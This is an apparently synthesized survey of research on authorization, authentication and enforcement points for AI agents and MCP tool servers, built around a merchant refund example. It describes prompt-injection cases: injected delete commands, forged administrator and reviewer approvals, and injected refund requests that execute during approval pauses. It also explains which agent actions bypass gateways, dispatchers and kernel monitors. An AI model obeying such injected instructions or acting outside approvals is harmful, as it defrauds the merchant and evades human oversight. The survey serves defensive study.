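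Finished coding agents often have stricter defaults, probably because their makers know which tools they ship. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project, and determines which ones an agent could bring about alone. In the mode where OpenAI's Codex asks for approval, 279 of the 597 achievable outcomes also required the user's involvement, while none did in its "Full Access" mode. Google's Gemini CLI required the user's involvement for 473 of 552 outcomes in its default mode and for seven in its "Yolo" mode.

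OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, could achieve 537 outcomes, all without involving the user. Its Plan mode removes the main agent's ordinary file editor but not the shell, so the same 537 outcomes remained achievable.

### Authorization in the source code of 6,137 tool servers

A tool server can make the check that a framework leaves out. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, studied how often servers do so, using the source code of 6,137 servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Their tool works in four steps:

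1. It finds the point where a request for each tool starts to run the server's own code. This is harder than it sounds, because developers register tools in at least seven ways.
2. It traces the functions that the tool can reach and notes any that run commands, touch files, use the network or control a device.
3. It looks along each path for an authorization check and determines whether the check applies to the current call and caller.
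4. If a path contains a check but its effect is unclear, it starts the server and calls the tool to find out whether the call succeeds.

Huang and colleagues classified 2,846 servers (46.4%) as insecure. In 1,279 of them, at least some tools had no authorization check. In 242, the server checked once, for example at start-up, and reused the result for every later call. The largest group, 1,639 servers, did some checking while running but relied on stored state or covered only some calls. The groups overlap, so their counts add up to more than 2,846.

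The merchant's order server would probably count as insecure because it uses one payment key for every caller. Huang and colleagues found the same design in a server for Slack, the workplace chat service. That server logs in once with a powerful token and uses it for every caller.

The 46.4% may be too low because it is a share of all 6,137 servers, and the study's breakdown lists 2,554 as secure, which leaves 737 in neither group. Among the 5,400 servers with a verdict, 52.7% were insecure. But the 46.4% may be too high because the study's tool misses some authorization checks, which can make a safe server look unsafe. In a test on 100 projects, it missed 7.7% of authorization in Python and 9.9% in JavaScript and TypeScript.

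The other reason is that reusing an authorization is dangerous only if a different caller can send requests to the server. Many tool servers run on one person's laptop as a child process of a single client, where the reuse may do no harm. The study counts a server's design as insecure even if its owner runs it as a single client's child process.

Popular servers were not more secure. Among servers with a verdict, about 65% of those with more than 1,000 GitHub stars were insecure, compared with 52% of those with 50 or fewer, though only 66 of the most popular servers had a verdict. Huang and colleagues separately analyzed 87 popular projects related to the protocol and found that eight (9%) had authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely. That 9% is a better guide to severe flaws in well-known projects than the 46.4% figure, which covers a much wider range of weaknesses.

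### Authentication on live tool servers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, searched two databases of internet-connected machines for signs of the Model Context Protocol and found 28,715 candidate servers. They sent each one the protocol's opening message and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. They checked 100 of these by hand and found one that was not a tool server.

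Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools with no authentication, 2,428 used OAuth, and 2,312 used a fixed token or key.

Many of the open servers probably had little to protect. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample and found that most were tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's customer database meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

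The protocol's history may explain some of this. Its first version, in November 2024, didn't require authentication for remote servers. The project introduced OAuth rules in March 2025 and revised them in June and November, so servers built to an early version may not follow the current rules.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) reports a much higher figure, with 91.8% of 414 live servers lacking OAuth. A server without OAuth may still require a token or key, so not all of these were necessarily open to everyone. In the one scan where Padilla counted servers that let anyone use their tools, 106 of 464 (23%) did. The sample also favours servers without OAuth, because Padilla excluded any that answered the opening message with an authentication error.

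These populations change quickly. Of the 464 servers in that scan, 193 (41.6%) were missing from the next one three days later. The gap between 23% and 40.55% may therefore reflect when and where each study collected its data as much as any difference in method.

### Why the two percentages cannot be added

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization decides what that caller may do. The merchant's order server could require every customer to log in and still let any of them cancel another customer's order. Zhou and colleagues would count that server as authenticated, while Huang and colleagues would look for the missing authorization check.

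The 46.4% and 40.55% figures can't be added to get the share of tool servers that are insecure, because a server can have both problems and the two studies used different samples. One examined published source code, much of which may never run on a public address, and the other examined running servers, whose code may be private.

Automated scanners produce even higher figures, but many of their alerts are false. For *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) assembled MCPZoo, a collection of 64,611 distinct tool servers, and got more than 37,000 running well enough to test. Existing security scanners rated 96.89% of the servers risky. The scanners often disagreed with one another, and when the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were real.

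This is a good reason to treat any automated count as an estimate and to give more weight to simple observations, such as whether a live server offers its tools to an unauthenticated client. It doesn't refute the 46.4%, because those scanners look for many problems besides missing authorization, and Huang and colleagues measured their own tool's error rates.

### Default configurations against Anderson's requirements

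The table applies Anderson's three requirements to each system as shipped. A missing check can't be tamper-proof or verifiable, so the last two columns assess the controls each system does have, usually its list of tools.

| Default configuration | Always invoked | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | No. The dispatcher checks the tool's name and usually the form of its arguments, but no policy. | No. The tool list is in the application's own process, where a tool that runs code could change it. | Partly. Mellafe Zuvic could trace both routes, but there is no policy check to verify. |
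| LlamaIndex | No. It runs any listed tool with the model's arguments. | No, for the same reason as LangChain. | Partly. One central dispatcher runs the tools, with no policy check to verify. |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Partly. Stripe checks the key's permissions on every request, but the toolkit doesn't check amounts or customers. | Partly. Stripe holds the key's permissions, but the list of actions is in the application. | Partly. The toolkit's code is public, but the remote server's code was outside the audit. |
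| CrewAI and AutoGen | No. Out-of-scope calls run. | No. Neither confines its tools by default. | Partly. *Delegation Without Trust* inspected the code that runs tools and found no check to verify. |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | No. Tools run without approval. | No. Tools are functions that the application runs. | Not shown. The evidence is Microsoft's documentation, not an audit of the code. |
| AI SDK | No. Tools with code to execute run automatically. | No. Tools are functions that the application runs. | Not shown. The evidence is documentation. |
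| Model Context Protocol | No. Authorization is optional. | Partly. A server that adopts it checks tokens outside the agent's process. | No. Each developer writes the check differently, so someone has to examine every server. |

The Stripe toolkit does best on the first requirement because the service that moves the money performs part of the check. An injected shell command that used the same key would be subject to the same restrictions.

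### What changes when developers turn the controls on

Lazer and colleagues also tested applications with controls switched on. In one case, the model behind the LangChain agent accepted injected commands to list and then delete a directory, but an approval step configured by the developer paused the commands before they reached the machine.

In another test, a project summary contained a request, supposedly from an administrator, to read a protected file. One agent extracted the request and passed it to a second agent that could read files. Without a check, the second agent disclosed the file in all four systems. When the researchers added a check that the first agent had the right to delegate the request, none of the systems disclosed the file. A forged approval from a "reviewer" also worked in all four systems until the researchers required a separate, structured record of the approval.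 For the merchant, the forgery could be an email claiming that the finance manager has already approved a refund.

Lazer and colleagues wrote some of these checks themselves, so the results describe particular applications, not what the frameworks guarantee. The results do show that a developer can add effective checks to all four systems.

Turning on such controls can change the "always invoked" mark to yes for the tools they cover. How easily a developer can leave a tool uncovered depends on the framework. Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* describes a setting that the developer applies to each tool, so a new tool without it runs unchecked. With the company's separate Agent Governance Toolkit, a developer can add policy middleware once for a whole agent, as in an example from May (Microsoft, 2026).

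That middleware runs in the same process as the agent, so it is still marked "no" for "tamper-proof". The AI SDK's approvals have a coverage gap instead, because they don't apply to tools that the model's provider runs on its own machines.

A developer who turns on OAuth in a tool server must still write the rule for who may refund invoice 1043. Developers also make mistakes with OAuth itself. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Some of these flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. The sample is not typical, because strict company access controls kept the researchers out of 316 other servers.

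### The vendors' reply

Vendors can reply that their documentation makes developers responsible for checks the framework omits by default. Microsoft calls agent security a "shared responsibility" in which its framework supplies the building blocks and developers validate inputs and configure tools. Microsoft says the framework doesn't limit the length or rate of requests because "it doesn't know what is reasonable for your scenario". That reasoning applies even more strongly to a limit on refunds.

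LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure* similarly excludes problems that affect only LangChain's users "without a LangChain-controlled vulnerability". If a merchant's agent pays a thief because nobody wrote a refund policy, LangChain could reasonably treat that as a fault in the merchant's application.

The critics largely accept this. Mellafe Zuvic describes the defaults as documented design choices and doesn't claim any is a vulnerability. *Delegation Without Trust* describes the weakness as a missing feature rather than an exploitable defect. Huang and colleagues attribute the reused authorizations to server developers, not to the protocol's specification.

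The reply is persuasive about who is to blame, but it doesn't make the default any safer. The thief gets the merchant's refund whether or not the check was listed on a policy page as the merchant's responsibility. The reply also relies on developers reading and following the guidance, and the owner of the exposed customer database evidently didn't mean to leave it open.

Sample code can make this worse, because many developers start by copying it. In one of Microsoft's complete examples, the first tool has approval turned off. A comment above it says this is only to keep the sample short and that production code should require approval. A developer who copies the function without the comment gets a tool that runs without approval. Similarly, 1,609 Android apps ended up with an advertising library's unsafe network settings.

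## Which actions each enforcement point sees and how much it knows about them

Where a developer adds a missing check determines which of the agent's actions reach it and how much information it has about them. A check in the dispatcher has the details of a refund but misses connections from the shell, while a check in the kernel covers both with far less detail.

### Fifteen paths from a decision to its effect

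Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to test how much of an agent's activity a control really covers. They began by listing the routes that a model's decision can take to its effect in real agent frameworks. The fifteen paths fall roughly into six groups:

- Inside the framework's own process, a tool can compute something purely in memory, or it can operate on files and connections directly.
- A tool can start another program, which either finishes before the tool call returns or keeps running afterwards.
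- The agent's code can open a network connection itself, or it can contact a helper on the same machine, such as a local database, that may pass the request on.
- The framework can call a tool server over HTTP, over standard input and output, or over another local channel. A tool's own code can also call a tool server.
- The agent can hand work to another agent, or to a scheduler that runs it later.
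- Some actions involve no ordinary tool call. A framework may apply a file change that it finds in the model's reply, a client may ask a tool server for a stored document, and a tool server may send a request back to the framework.

Two AI models helped with the list by proposing paths and reviewing each other's suggestions, and it may be incomplete. Agents also use some paths far more often than others, so a control that checks 13 of the 15 does not necessarily check 87% of an agent's actions. For an agent that acts only through remote tool servers, a control that checks only that path could be enough.

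### Coverage of eight designs

Toyoda and colleagues then worked out which paths each of eight designs would check. A path counts as checked if it passes through a point where a policy could stop the action, whether or not the policy makes the right decision.

| Design | Paths checked | Information available to the check |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | None |
| Gateway in front of remote tool servers | 1 | Content and headers of each request |
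| The same gateway, with direct network connections blocked | 1, and 1 blocked | The same |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3, and 1 blocked | The same |
| The framework's own permission chain | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Permission chain plus a gateway for remote tool servers | 5 | Both of the above |
| Policy engine inside the framework's process | 5 | Argument values |
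| Kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

These counts leave out paths whose outcome depends on the setup. For example, when a tool's own code calls a tool server, a gateway checks that call only if the code sends it through the gateway.

The framework's permission chain checks in-memory tools, programs that finish within their tool call, and the three ordinary ways of calling a tool server. The kernel sees every action except in-memory tools, which make no system calls, and possibly work handed to a scheduler, depending on where the control places its hooks.

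Every design except the kernel one misses five paths: direct operations from the framework's process, requests through a local helper, scheduled work, programs that keep running after their tool call ends, and requests from a tool server back to the framework. Most of the products Toyoda and colleagues classified use the designs with narrower coverage, and gateways are the largest group.

The count of five makes dispatchers look slightly worse than they are. Toyoda and colleagues use Claude Code's Read, Write and Edit tools as their example of direct operations, but a hook like Anthropic's example for `.env` files can block such an edit before it runs. The hook checks the request, which names the file, but the dispatcher doesn't check the write that the tool's code then performs. This matters only if the tool does something its arguments don't indicate, like the one Adam and colleagues described,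 whose code also sends usage statistics that its description doesn't mention.

### The merchant's actions under each design

If the merchant uses Stripe for payments, the same refund can take different paths. Stripe's toolkit works with frameworks such as LangChain and builds on Stripe's Python library, so the refund tool can be a function that runs in the framework's process and contacts Stripe directly. Stripe also hosts a remote tool server and publishes one that the merchant can run on its own machine.

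A plain gateway would check the refund request only if the merchant used the remote server. Routing local servers through the gateway would let it check requests sent through them too, but not requests sent directly to Stripe. A check at the dispatcher would receive the amount and account in all three arrangements. In the direct arrangement, guardscope would count the connection to Stripe as one that the dispatcher doesn't check, but ScopeGate could still refuse the tool call before the tool connected.

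If a developer replaced the remote server with the toolkit, perhaps to make refunds faster, the refunds would therefore no longer pass through the gateway, even though the refund policy had not changed.

The table below applies the derived results to some of the agent's other actions. "Full gateway" means all tool servers are behind the gateway and the network blocks direct connections.

| Action | Plain gateway | Full gateway | Dispatcher | Kernel |
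|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up a customer's past refunds in memory | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ask the local order server to cancel an order | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start a log search in the shell | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Open a connection from a shell command | No | Blocked | No | Yes |
| Continue a program after its tool call has returned | No | No | No | Yes |
| Run a nightly report from the system's scheduler | No | No | No | Depends on hooks |

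Each row covers the action itself, not the tool call that may have led to it. For example, the dispatcher can refuse the shell command that schedules a nightly report, but once it allows the command, it does not check what the report does each night.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about records of an agent's activity. An application's own trace covers only the events its developers chose to expose, so it may omit the work of generated scripts, compiled programs and child processes, which the kernel can still record.

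### Comparing a control's log with the kernel's record

A vendor can describe its product as checking every action, and the product's log won't contradict this, because actions that bypass a control leave no entry in its log. Guardscope compares the log with an independent record from the kernel:

1. It sets up one of the eight designs and sends an action that the policy must refuse. The test continues only if the control refuses the action and logs the refusal. Without this step, a control that was still starting up could appear to have missed actions.
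2. It replays a fixed script of 15 actions through a real agent framework. No model takes part, so every run contains the same actions.
3. A separate sensor called Tracee records what happens in the kernel. The control under test can't change the sensor or choose a different one.
4. Guardscope matches the two records. Tool requests carry identifiers that should reappear in the control's log. If an action left no log entry, guardscope recognizes it in the kernel's record by its target, such as a particular file or address.
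5. It classifies each action as checked and allowed, checked and denied, bypassed, or prevented by something outside the policy, such as a network block. If the evidence is unclear, it labels the action indeterminate.

A logged denial counts only if the kernel's record contains no trace of the action. This catches a control that logs a refusal but doesn't stop the action.

The script's 15 actions cover only four of the 15 paths: tool calls over HTTP, tool calls over standard input and output, direct operations, and direct network connections. The results for the other 11 paths come from analysis of the designs, and nobody has yet confirmed them with guardscope.

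### Measured coverage

Toyoda and colleagues ran the gateway tests mainly with Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, and the results matched their analysis. With a plain gateway, only tool calls over HTTP produced decisions. Blocking other network traffic stopped the script's two direct connections, and the kernel's record confirmed that neither had gone through. Routing local tool servers through the gateway also produced decisions for calls over standard input and output. The plain gateway test gave the same counts with a second agent framework, which suggests that the placement matters more than the framework.

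Checks inside the framework covered all seven tool calls in the script. They missed the other eight actions, which wrote files, started processes, opened connections or read credentials without going through a tool call.

The kernel results fell well short of the 13 paths in the analysis. Toyoda and colleagues tested ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues' system for enforcing rules in the Linux kernel. ActPlane checked and allowed six actions, denied one by killing a process as it started, and missed eight. The eight were all seven tool calls and one network message of a type that ActPlane is documented as not covering.

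These results are consistent with the analysis, because 13 is the most that a control in the kernel could check. The kernel handles every message to a tool server, but a control can act on a message only if it has a hook at the right point. ActPlane's hooks didn't cover the tool calls. ActPlane also loaded on only one of the three Linux kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried.

In Zheng and colleagues' own tests, ActPlane detected 77% of violations. The tool-call defences detected 34% to 40%, and almost none of those hidden behind a harmless-looking file.

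Neither set of tests shows how often a covered action would get the right decision in practice. Toyoda and colleagues deliberately measured only coverage, and a badly written policy can allow a checked action that it should block.

### A refund at the dispatcher and in the kernel

Suppose the model asks the agent to refund $40 to account X. A check at the dispatcher receives the name of the refund tool, the amount, the account and possibly the conversation. A check in the kernel might detect that process 4121 is opening a connection to one of the payment company's addresses on port 443, but it could not distinguish this refund from a $4,500 refund to a stranger.

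*AgentSight* (2025), which presents a tool for tracing agents, uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between an agent's aims and its system calls. A monitor in the kernel also has to distinguish the agent's activity from that of everything else running on the machine.

Even a complete record of system calls may not be enough to judge an action. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes to the file listing a computer's scheduled jobs. The write would be legitimate if the merchant's staff had asked for a nightly report, but it could also be the start of an attack, and the system call is the same in both cases.

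Bao and colleagues' tool, AgentLoupe, tries to recover this missing information. It reads the agent's messages to and from the model before encryption or after decryption, labels each exchange, and attaches the label to the processes and files that the exchange affects. An investigator can then trace a scheduled job to the conversation that created it, even if the job runs hours later. In three programming tasks, AgentLoupe added at most 8% to the running time. But it records actions without blocking them, and Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often its labels are wrong.

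*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes how a rule can lose its meaning as it moves between parts of a system. In its example, a user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The system turns this permission into a credential for sending mail, which drops the limits on recipient and content. The mail service checks the credential correctly, but it would also accept a message to Bob.

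They express the requirement as

α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here *P* is the approved policy, and M(*P*) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. ℰ gives every effect those controls allow, α describes these effects in the policy's terms, and ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. The formula requires the policy to permit every effect the controls allow.

The merchant's policy permits refunds of at most $200 to verified accounts. Suppose a kernel rule implements this policy by allowing the agent to connect to the payment company. Even if the kernel enforces the rule perfectly, it fails the requirement because it also allows a $4,500 refund to a stranger. Zhou and Zhang conclude that the service's own check must include the missing limits, or something must enforce them before the request reaches the service. The merchant could enforce them in the refund service, at the dispatcher,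 or in a proxy that decrypts the traffic.

### How much context the rules need

Zheng and colleagues studied how often rules for agents depend on information that a kernel doesn't have. In May 2026, they collected the agent instruction files, such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`, from 64 popular software projects. These files contained 2,116 statements, of which 1,361 (64%) were instructions to do or avoid something. The rest described the project.

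They sorted the 1,361 policies by what a system would need to observe to enforce them:

| What the policy concerns | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer `const` to `let` |
| A single system event | 29% | Never push directly to the main branch |
| A sequence of events or a flow of data | 16% | Run all the tests before committing |

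Of the policies, 83% concerned something that a system could observe in principle. But the largest share of these concerned file contents, which ActPlane's hooks don't inspect. Only 607 policies (45%) were of the kinds that ActPlane was designed to enforce.

Observing an action is often not enough to apply a policy to it. Of the 1,127 policies about observable actions, only 26.4% named all the necessary commands, files and patterns. The other 73.6% needed more context. Of the 1,127, 64.2% needed information about the project, such as which command runs "all the tests", and 9.4% needed information about the current task, such as whether the user had approved a change. Policies about sequences of events needed context most often, in 95% of cases.

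This obstacle to kernel enforcement is smaller than it looks from the 73.6% figure. Someone can work out facts about a project in advance and write them into a rule, and a language model can do much of that work. In Zheng and colleagues' test, a model turned all 607 suitable policies into rules that compiled, for about three cents each, though a rule that compiles can still be wrong. Context from the current task is harder to supply in advance because it may not exist when the agent starts.

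The study is also about software projects, and many of the policies concern code quality rather than security, so it can't show what share of a merchant's payment rules need context, though some clearly do. The merchant can prepare the list of verified accounts beforehand, much like project context, but whether a refund answers a customer's complaint depends on the task.

### Arguments from trusted sources that nobody authorized

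A check at the dispatcher can also lack the information it needs. Many defences against prompt injection trace where each argument came from and block values from untrusted documents. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) studies cases where checking the source isn't enough. For example, a user might ask an agent to send a summary to "my manager", and the agent might pick the legal team's address from the company directory. The source check accepts the address because the directory is trustworthy, but the user never authorized that recipient.

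The merchant could have the same problem if a staff member asked the agent to refund Ms Ortega and the agent chose a different Ortega from the list of verified accounts. ScopeGate would allow the refund if it was within the ceiling, because the only thing it checks about the account is whether it is on the list.

Ameur and colleagues' system, IntentFlow, begins by turning the user's request into a list of what the user authorized, such as the action, the recipient and the file. A directory translates phrases like "my manager" into addresses. IntentFlow then examines each argument that determines whom or what the call will reach. For an argument *a* with value *v*, it requires

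IntentAuthorizes(*v*, *a*, *I*) ∧ ProvenanceAllowed(*v*, role(*a*), *P*)

where *I* is the user's intent and *P* is the policy on sources. In other words, the user must have authorized the value, and it must have come from an acceptable source for that kind of argument.

One test contained 50 legitimate tasks and 50 in which the agent proposed an unauthorized value from a trusted source. A check based only on a value's source let all 50 unauthorized calls through. IntentFlow blocked all 50 and allowed all the legitimate tasks.

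Ameur and colleagues also tested a stricter check, modelled loosely on CaMeL, which accepted a value only if it appeared word for word in the request. It blocked all 50 unauthorized calls but also refused 16 of the 50 legitimate tasks. Three of the refused tasks identified a person by a phrase such as "my manager", and 13 identified a service by a familiar name instead of its address. The check received the right arguments but lacked the directory needed to interpret them.

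IntentFlow's results depended on its own hand-compiled directories. In another test with 30 legitimate requests to network services, it allowed only 14, because it blocks addresses it can't match to the request. Asking the user about uncertain cases raised this to 28, on the optimistic assumption that the user always answers correctly.

The test conditions also considerably favored IntentFlow. Ameur and colleagues gave it the correct list of what each user had authorized and specified which arguments determined a call's target. When their software had to identify such arguments in unfamiliar tools, it missed 25.9% of them. The main tasks were synthetic, and Ameur and colleagues wrote the competing checks themselves, as simplified versions. The results show that comparing arguments with the user's request can catch errors that source checks miss, but not how well IntentFlow would work in a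 real company.

For the merchant's support agent, IntentFlow would have the same weakness as Google's judge model, because the request is itself a customer's email. The merchant would have to compare the account with its own records of who bought what.

### Which combination covers the most

Adding a gateway for remote tool servers to the framework's permission chain does not raise the number of checked paths above five, because every ordinary call to a remote tool server has already passed through the dispatcher. The gateway checks these calls a second time, but with more information, since it receives the exact request that leaves the framework, including its headers.

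Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining designs outside the kernel adds information but not coverage. This is true of the five paths that escape all of those designs, since no combination of them would check those actions. But their analysis supports a small exception, because a network block stops direct connections, which the permission chain doesn't check. A merchant who used both would control more paths than with the permission chain alone.

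Combining a check in the framework with one in the kernel gives the widest coverage. In principle, the kernel covers 13 paths and the framework adds in-memory tools, which leaves only scheduled work in doubt. In tests, the framework checked the seven tool calls that ActPlane missed, and ActPlane checked seven of the eight actions that the framework missed. Together they would have covered 14 of the script's 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues tested them separately.

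The framework's check has the amount and account for a refund that the model requests through a tool, but the kernel's check has neither for a refund that a shell command sends. The merchant can avoid this problem by using the kernel to block refunds sent directly from the shell, instead of using it to judge each one. A kernel rule could allow only the refund program to connect to the payment company, so that every refund from the merchant's machine had to go through that program. The refund program could then refuse any request that the dispatcher hadn't checked.

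For this to work, the refund function needs its own process. The kernel can apply different rules to different processes, but it can't distinguish between functions in the same process. If the refund function stays in the framework's process, a rule that lets it reach the payment company will let every other tool in that process do the same.

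## Whether an approval still governs the action when it runs

A system can check every call and still run an action that is no longer authorized, because the facts can change between the check and the action. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this when they set out complete mediation: if a system remembers the result of an authority check, it must update that result whenever the authority changes. They also considered an owner who withdraws access to a file while someone is using it. Letting that person finish may expose data the owner has just realized is sensitive, but cutting them off at once may severely disrupt their work.

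Security engineers call the delay between checking an action and running it the gap between time of check and time of use. The flaw that CQUAL exposed in Linux's file locking was an example, because the kernel could check one file and then lock another. That gap lasted a tiny fraction of a second, but it can last minutes or longer when a person has to approve an agent's action.

### An approval for one exact refund

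Suppose the merchant's staff must approve each refund, and an employee approves $45 to the kettle customer's verified account for invoice 1043. If the framework records only that the employee approved the refund tool, the model could read another email and use the approval to send $190 to a different account. The approval must therefore specify the amount, account and invoice, and the software must compare all three with the refund request before sending it.

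It is still not enough for the refund request's arguments to match the approved ones. Before the refund runs, the employee may withdraw the approval, or the customer may get the $45 back through the website. In either case, the merchant no longer wants to pay the refund, even though the request is exactly the one the employee approved.

Both kinds of failure have occurred in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for since-fixed flaws in three coding and personal agents. In 12, the product did something the approval didn't cover, although nothing had changed since the approval was given. In the other five, the product still honored the approval after a change, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern one product, OpenClaw, so the collection doesn't give a general failure rate.

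In October 2026, agent software also differed in how it tied approvals to actions. LangChain's approval middleware matched approvals to waiting calls by their position in a list. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, ran every waiting action once the user confirmed. Neither rechecked the approval policy or outside facts when the tool ran. OpenAI's Agents SDK looked up a decision tied to the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments. This check should stop the $190 refund, but not a $45 refund that the customer has already received another way.

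### Four guarantees that a pause implies

Many frameworks let a developer pause an agent until a person approves an action. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, set out what an operator would reasonably expect from such controls:

- Approval: no consequential action in the run takes effect between the pause and the decision.
- Rejection: a rejected action never takes effect.
- Resumption: each action takes effect at most once, even if the framework repeats earlier steps when it resumes.
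- Cancellation and timeout: once the caller learns that the run has stopped, nothing further takes effect.

An action "takes effect" when the tool can no longer cancel it, for example when the payment company captures a payment.

Khan inferred this implied contract from the names of the controls, the vendors' documentation and common advice to developers, because no framework has a formal specification that covers all of it. Khan tested six frameworks with small scripted programs and no model, and none met the contract. Khan describes the failures as a mismatch with expectations and leaves it to the maintainers to say which are bugs.

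| Guarantee | Broke it | Kept it | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval and rejection | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK | None | CrewAI, which offers review only after a tool has run |
| Resumption | LangGraph, LangGraph.js | LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK | CrewAI |
| Cancellation and timeout | All six, in at least one configuration | None | None |

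In the approval failures, the pause holds back one part of the run while other parts continue. In the merchant's case, a refund could go out while the approval request was still on the employee's screen, and clicking "reject" would not reverse it. Answering faster wouldn't help, because in the tests the action took effect before the framework could receive any answer.

The resumption results are more encouraging. Three frameworks store completed work and don't repeat it, so frameworks can provide at least that guarantee themselves.

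### How often actions take effect during a pause

Khan also ran four live models in LangGraph, 300 times each. In 215 of the 1,200 runs (18%), an action took effect despite the pause. The count was 133 for GPT-4o, 56 for Llama 3.3 70B, 26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for a DeepSeek model. Khan picked the three tasks because they were likely to expose the gap, and the models are no longer the strongest available. The results therefore show that real models can reach the failure, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

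For a more natural test, Khan used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks written by other researchers. GPT-4o and a Claude model mostly looked up information in parallel and then made consequential calls one at a time. GPT-4o requested at least one change in 52 batches, and nine of those contained two or more. The Claude model never requested more than one change in a batch. Khan concludes that the everyday gap is latent, meaning that it is severe but rarely occurs because of how current models behave.

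That habit depends on the task. When Khan chose tasks that required two separate consequential steps, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Such tasks also appear in τ-bench, where the reference solutions for 45 of the 115 retail tasks contain at least two changes. An attacker can also override the habit. When a support ticket contained an injected request for a refund, the refund went out during the pause in 121 of 400 runs across four models.

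Public bug reports support only part of this. Khan found 13 relevant reports on three projects' issue trackers, including some from users whose agents repeated work or carried on after cancellation. Five concern approvals, but none describes an action that took effect while somebody was deciding. Such cases may go unreported because operators don't notice them, but that is a guess.

### SoundGate

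If several parts of a run can act at the same time and an approval pauses only one of them, there are three possibilities. The framework can make every other action wait, which loses the speed of working in parallel. It can let them through, which is the failure Khan measured. Or a separate component can hold each action until that action is approved or denied. A framework could include that component, but the merchant would then depend on every framework it uses to build and maintain it.

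Khan built it as an external program called SoundGate. A short wrapper around each tool sends the gate an identifier for the run, a key that names the action, and a note of whether the action needs approval. The tool acts only if the gate answers "release". The gate works through these steps:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses. This fences off any part of the run that is still working.
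2. If it has already released this key in this run, it refuses the action as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses again.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise it releases the action and records the key.

An approval releases a held action once, unless someone has cancelled the run. A rejection is permanent. The hold applies only to the submitted action, so the merchant's agent could keep searching the logs while a refund waited.

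In the same 1,200 live runs, the reviewer rejected the actions and SoundGate let none of them through. It also stopped the injected refund in all 121 runs where the refund had gone out during the pause.

The gate receives the key but not the refund's amount or account. If the merchant's key is "refund for invoice 1043", approving it doesn't fix how much the tool then pays. Khan's alternative is to compute the key from all the arguments, so that any change produces a new key and needs a new approval. But then a later $44 request on the same invoice doesn't count as a duplicate of the $45 refund. Duplicate checks also apply only within a run, so another conversation about the same kettle could lead to another refund if an employee approved it. The merchant still needs the refund service to check its own invoice records.

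### Verification and cost of the gate

SoundGate's decision rules are short enough to verify. Khan wrote a model of the gate and proved its four guarantees for requests that arrive one at a time. For a few runs and keys, an automatic checker then explored every order in which requests, decisions and cancellations could arrive. It found no violation, and the largest case had about 75 million states. A further proof covers any number of runs and keys.

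These results concern the model, so Khan also compared it with the actual program on 12 million random operations and found no difference. The process exposed two faults in earlier versions, one of which could release the same action twice. This is strong evidence that the gate makes the right decisions, though Khan does not claim it proves the deployed program correct.

The gate took about 53 microseconds to respond when it kept its records in memory. When it first saved each decision to disk, so that a crash couldn't erase it, the typical delay was about 7 to 11 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a person takes to approve a refund. In 20 τ-bench conversations with automatic approval, the gate released all 20 legitimate changes and added about 1.1 milliseconds to each. If the gate is down, the wrapper refuses, so an outage would stop the merchant's refunds.

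### Checking again at the moment of effect

SoundGate enforces a decision but doesn't check whether the reasons for it still hold. Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, in which the service that makes a change checks the authority for it at that moment. A valid justification has five parts:

- The approval is still in force.
- The facts it relied on are still true.
- Any earlier steps it depends on are complete.
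- The request matches the approved action exactly.
- The part of the run that makes the request is still allowed to act.

If *x* is the current state together with the exact action, and *C* is the set of available justifications, the rule is

CTA(*x*, *C*) ≡ ∃*J* ∈ *C*: Valid(*x*, *J*)

At least one justification *J* must pass every test by itself. Suppose an employee approves the kettle refund, and the invoice then changes because the customer returns part of the order. A second employee approves the refund for the changed invoice but then withdraws that approval. The first approval is still in force, but it relied on the old invoice. A program that checks separately whether some approval is in force and whether some approval matches the invoice would find that both are true and pay the refund. Commit-time authorization refuses the refund because neither approval passes both tests.

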